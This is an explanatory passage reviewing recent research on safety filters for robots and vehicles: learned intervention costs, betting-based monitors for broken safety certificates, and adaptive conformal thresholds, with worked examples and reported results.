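Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, don't need an error bound because they leave the barrier fixed. Their network only predicts how much the filter will have to intervene later, and the filter uses this prediction to choose among actions the barrier permits. A bad prediction can make the filter intervene too often but can't make it unsafe. In a simulated quadrotor task with 100 new starting positions, the network halved total intervention. Engineers still have to supply a valid barrier and a correct model.

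### Watching for a broken certificate

A certificate can become invalid after deployment, for example because a motor wears out. Giacobbe and colleagues describe a monitor that detects this by betting against the certificate. It starts with one unit of imaginary money, stakes part of it at each step on the certificate's value rising more than it should, and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, no bet has a positive expected gain, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/20, however long the system runs.

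In the paper's example, a robot moves 1 centimetre towards a target with probability 0.75 and slips back 1 centimetre with probability 0.25. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target. With a fixed stake of one half, each forward step multiplies the monitor's wealth by 0.875 and each slip multiplies it by 1.375, so the average factor is 1. If the robot starts slipping half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after a little over 30 steps.

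Smaller changes are much harder to detect. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step, three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in only 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all three versions detected every failure, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations depending on the version. They also changed the dynamics for 16 trained controller-certificate pairs. The best version raised an alarm in 43.1% of these runs, compared with about 11% for the other two.

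Slow detection matters because of the error term. If a certificate between 0 and 1 rises by c = 0.01 per step, its bound becomes useless within 100 steps. Even with a well-chosen stake, the detection theorem guarantees an alarm with 95% probability only after about 480,000 observations. As c shrinks, the bound weakens proportionally more slowly, but the number of observations needed grows as 1/c². An alarm may come sooner than the theorem guarantees, but the absence of one is poor evidence that a certificate still holds.

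### Adjusting the threshold during use

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, let the filter correct itself during use. Their method, ACoFi, starts with a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value V and a critic Q that predicts it for each action. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a margin that should cover a chosen share of future errors. The standard version assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is false for a moving robot. The adaptive version changes the margin as errors occur:

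1. After each step, the filter calculates a target from the learned value of the new state and records how far the critic's prediction was above it.
2. It sets a margin q that would have covered a share 1 − αₜ of the recorded errors.
3. It permits the task policy's next action only if the critic's prediction exceeds a safety threshold by at least q. Otherwise, a learned backup policy acts.
4. If the latest error exceeded the margin, the filter lowers αₜ, which raises q. If not, it raises αₜ slightly.

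The update is αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ), where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 after an excessive error and 0 otherwise. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of errors = αT + (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / λ.

If αₜ falls close to zero, the margin becomes infinite and the next step can't count as an error, so αₜ never falls far below zero. The number of errors can therefore exceed αT by at most a constant. In the long run, the task policy's actions lead to a learned value below the chosen threshold on at most a fraction α of steps.

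This argument makes no assumption about the critic's accuracy, so it can't guarantee a limit on real violations. Suppose the network mistakes a glass door for open space. The learned value stays high up to the door, the prediction matches the target at every step, and the filter records no error when the robot hits the glass. The prediction and target come from the same learned function, so the errors measure only inconsistency within that function. The learned value can also be low when the robot is safe, which causes a false alarm.

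Even with a perfect value function, a limit on the share of steps that are errors would guarantee little about any single episode, because one step into a state with a negative true value makes a crash unavoidable. If every episode lasted 1,000 steps and contained one such step, the share would be 0.1%, but every episode would end in a crash. The limit is also weak for short runs. With α = α₁ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the stated bound allows 0.2T + 17 errors in T steps, which is 137 errors in 600 steps and would allow all of the first 21 steps to be errors.

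Huriot and colleagues call this a "soft" guarantee and say they don't certify the backup policy. They state the limit for the steps on which the task policy acts, but their proof averages over all steps. If the task policy acts on only 60% of steps and α is 0.2, up to a third of its actions could lead to values below the threshold.

The first test used a simulated car that steered from overhead images, with 16 runs per setting and α = 0.2. Under the training conditions, the learned value was too low on an average of 15.0 of about 600 steps without a filter, 1.2 with a fixed threshold and none with the adaptive one. With random disturbances to both speed and steering, the averages were 17.8, 3.4 and 2.4, respectively. Even the unfiltered car was far below the 20% limit, so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement, which came from the changing margin.

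The second task was a harder navigation problem from Safety Gymnasium, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The table gives averages per run.

| Filter | Steps with too low a learned value | Steps under the backup policy | Lowest learned value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | none | −0.294 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | −0.107 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | −0.090 | 0.96 |
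| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | −0.077 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | −0.060 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter was better than the fixed one by this measure and used the backup policy about as often. Both reduced the number of goals by roughly 80% or more. The lowest learned value was negative on average even with the strictest setting, which means the car entered states the network rated as beyond rescue. It is unclear how many of these states led to a collision, because the results count low learned values rather than collisions.
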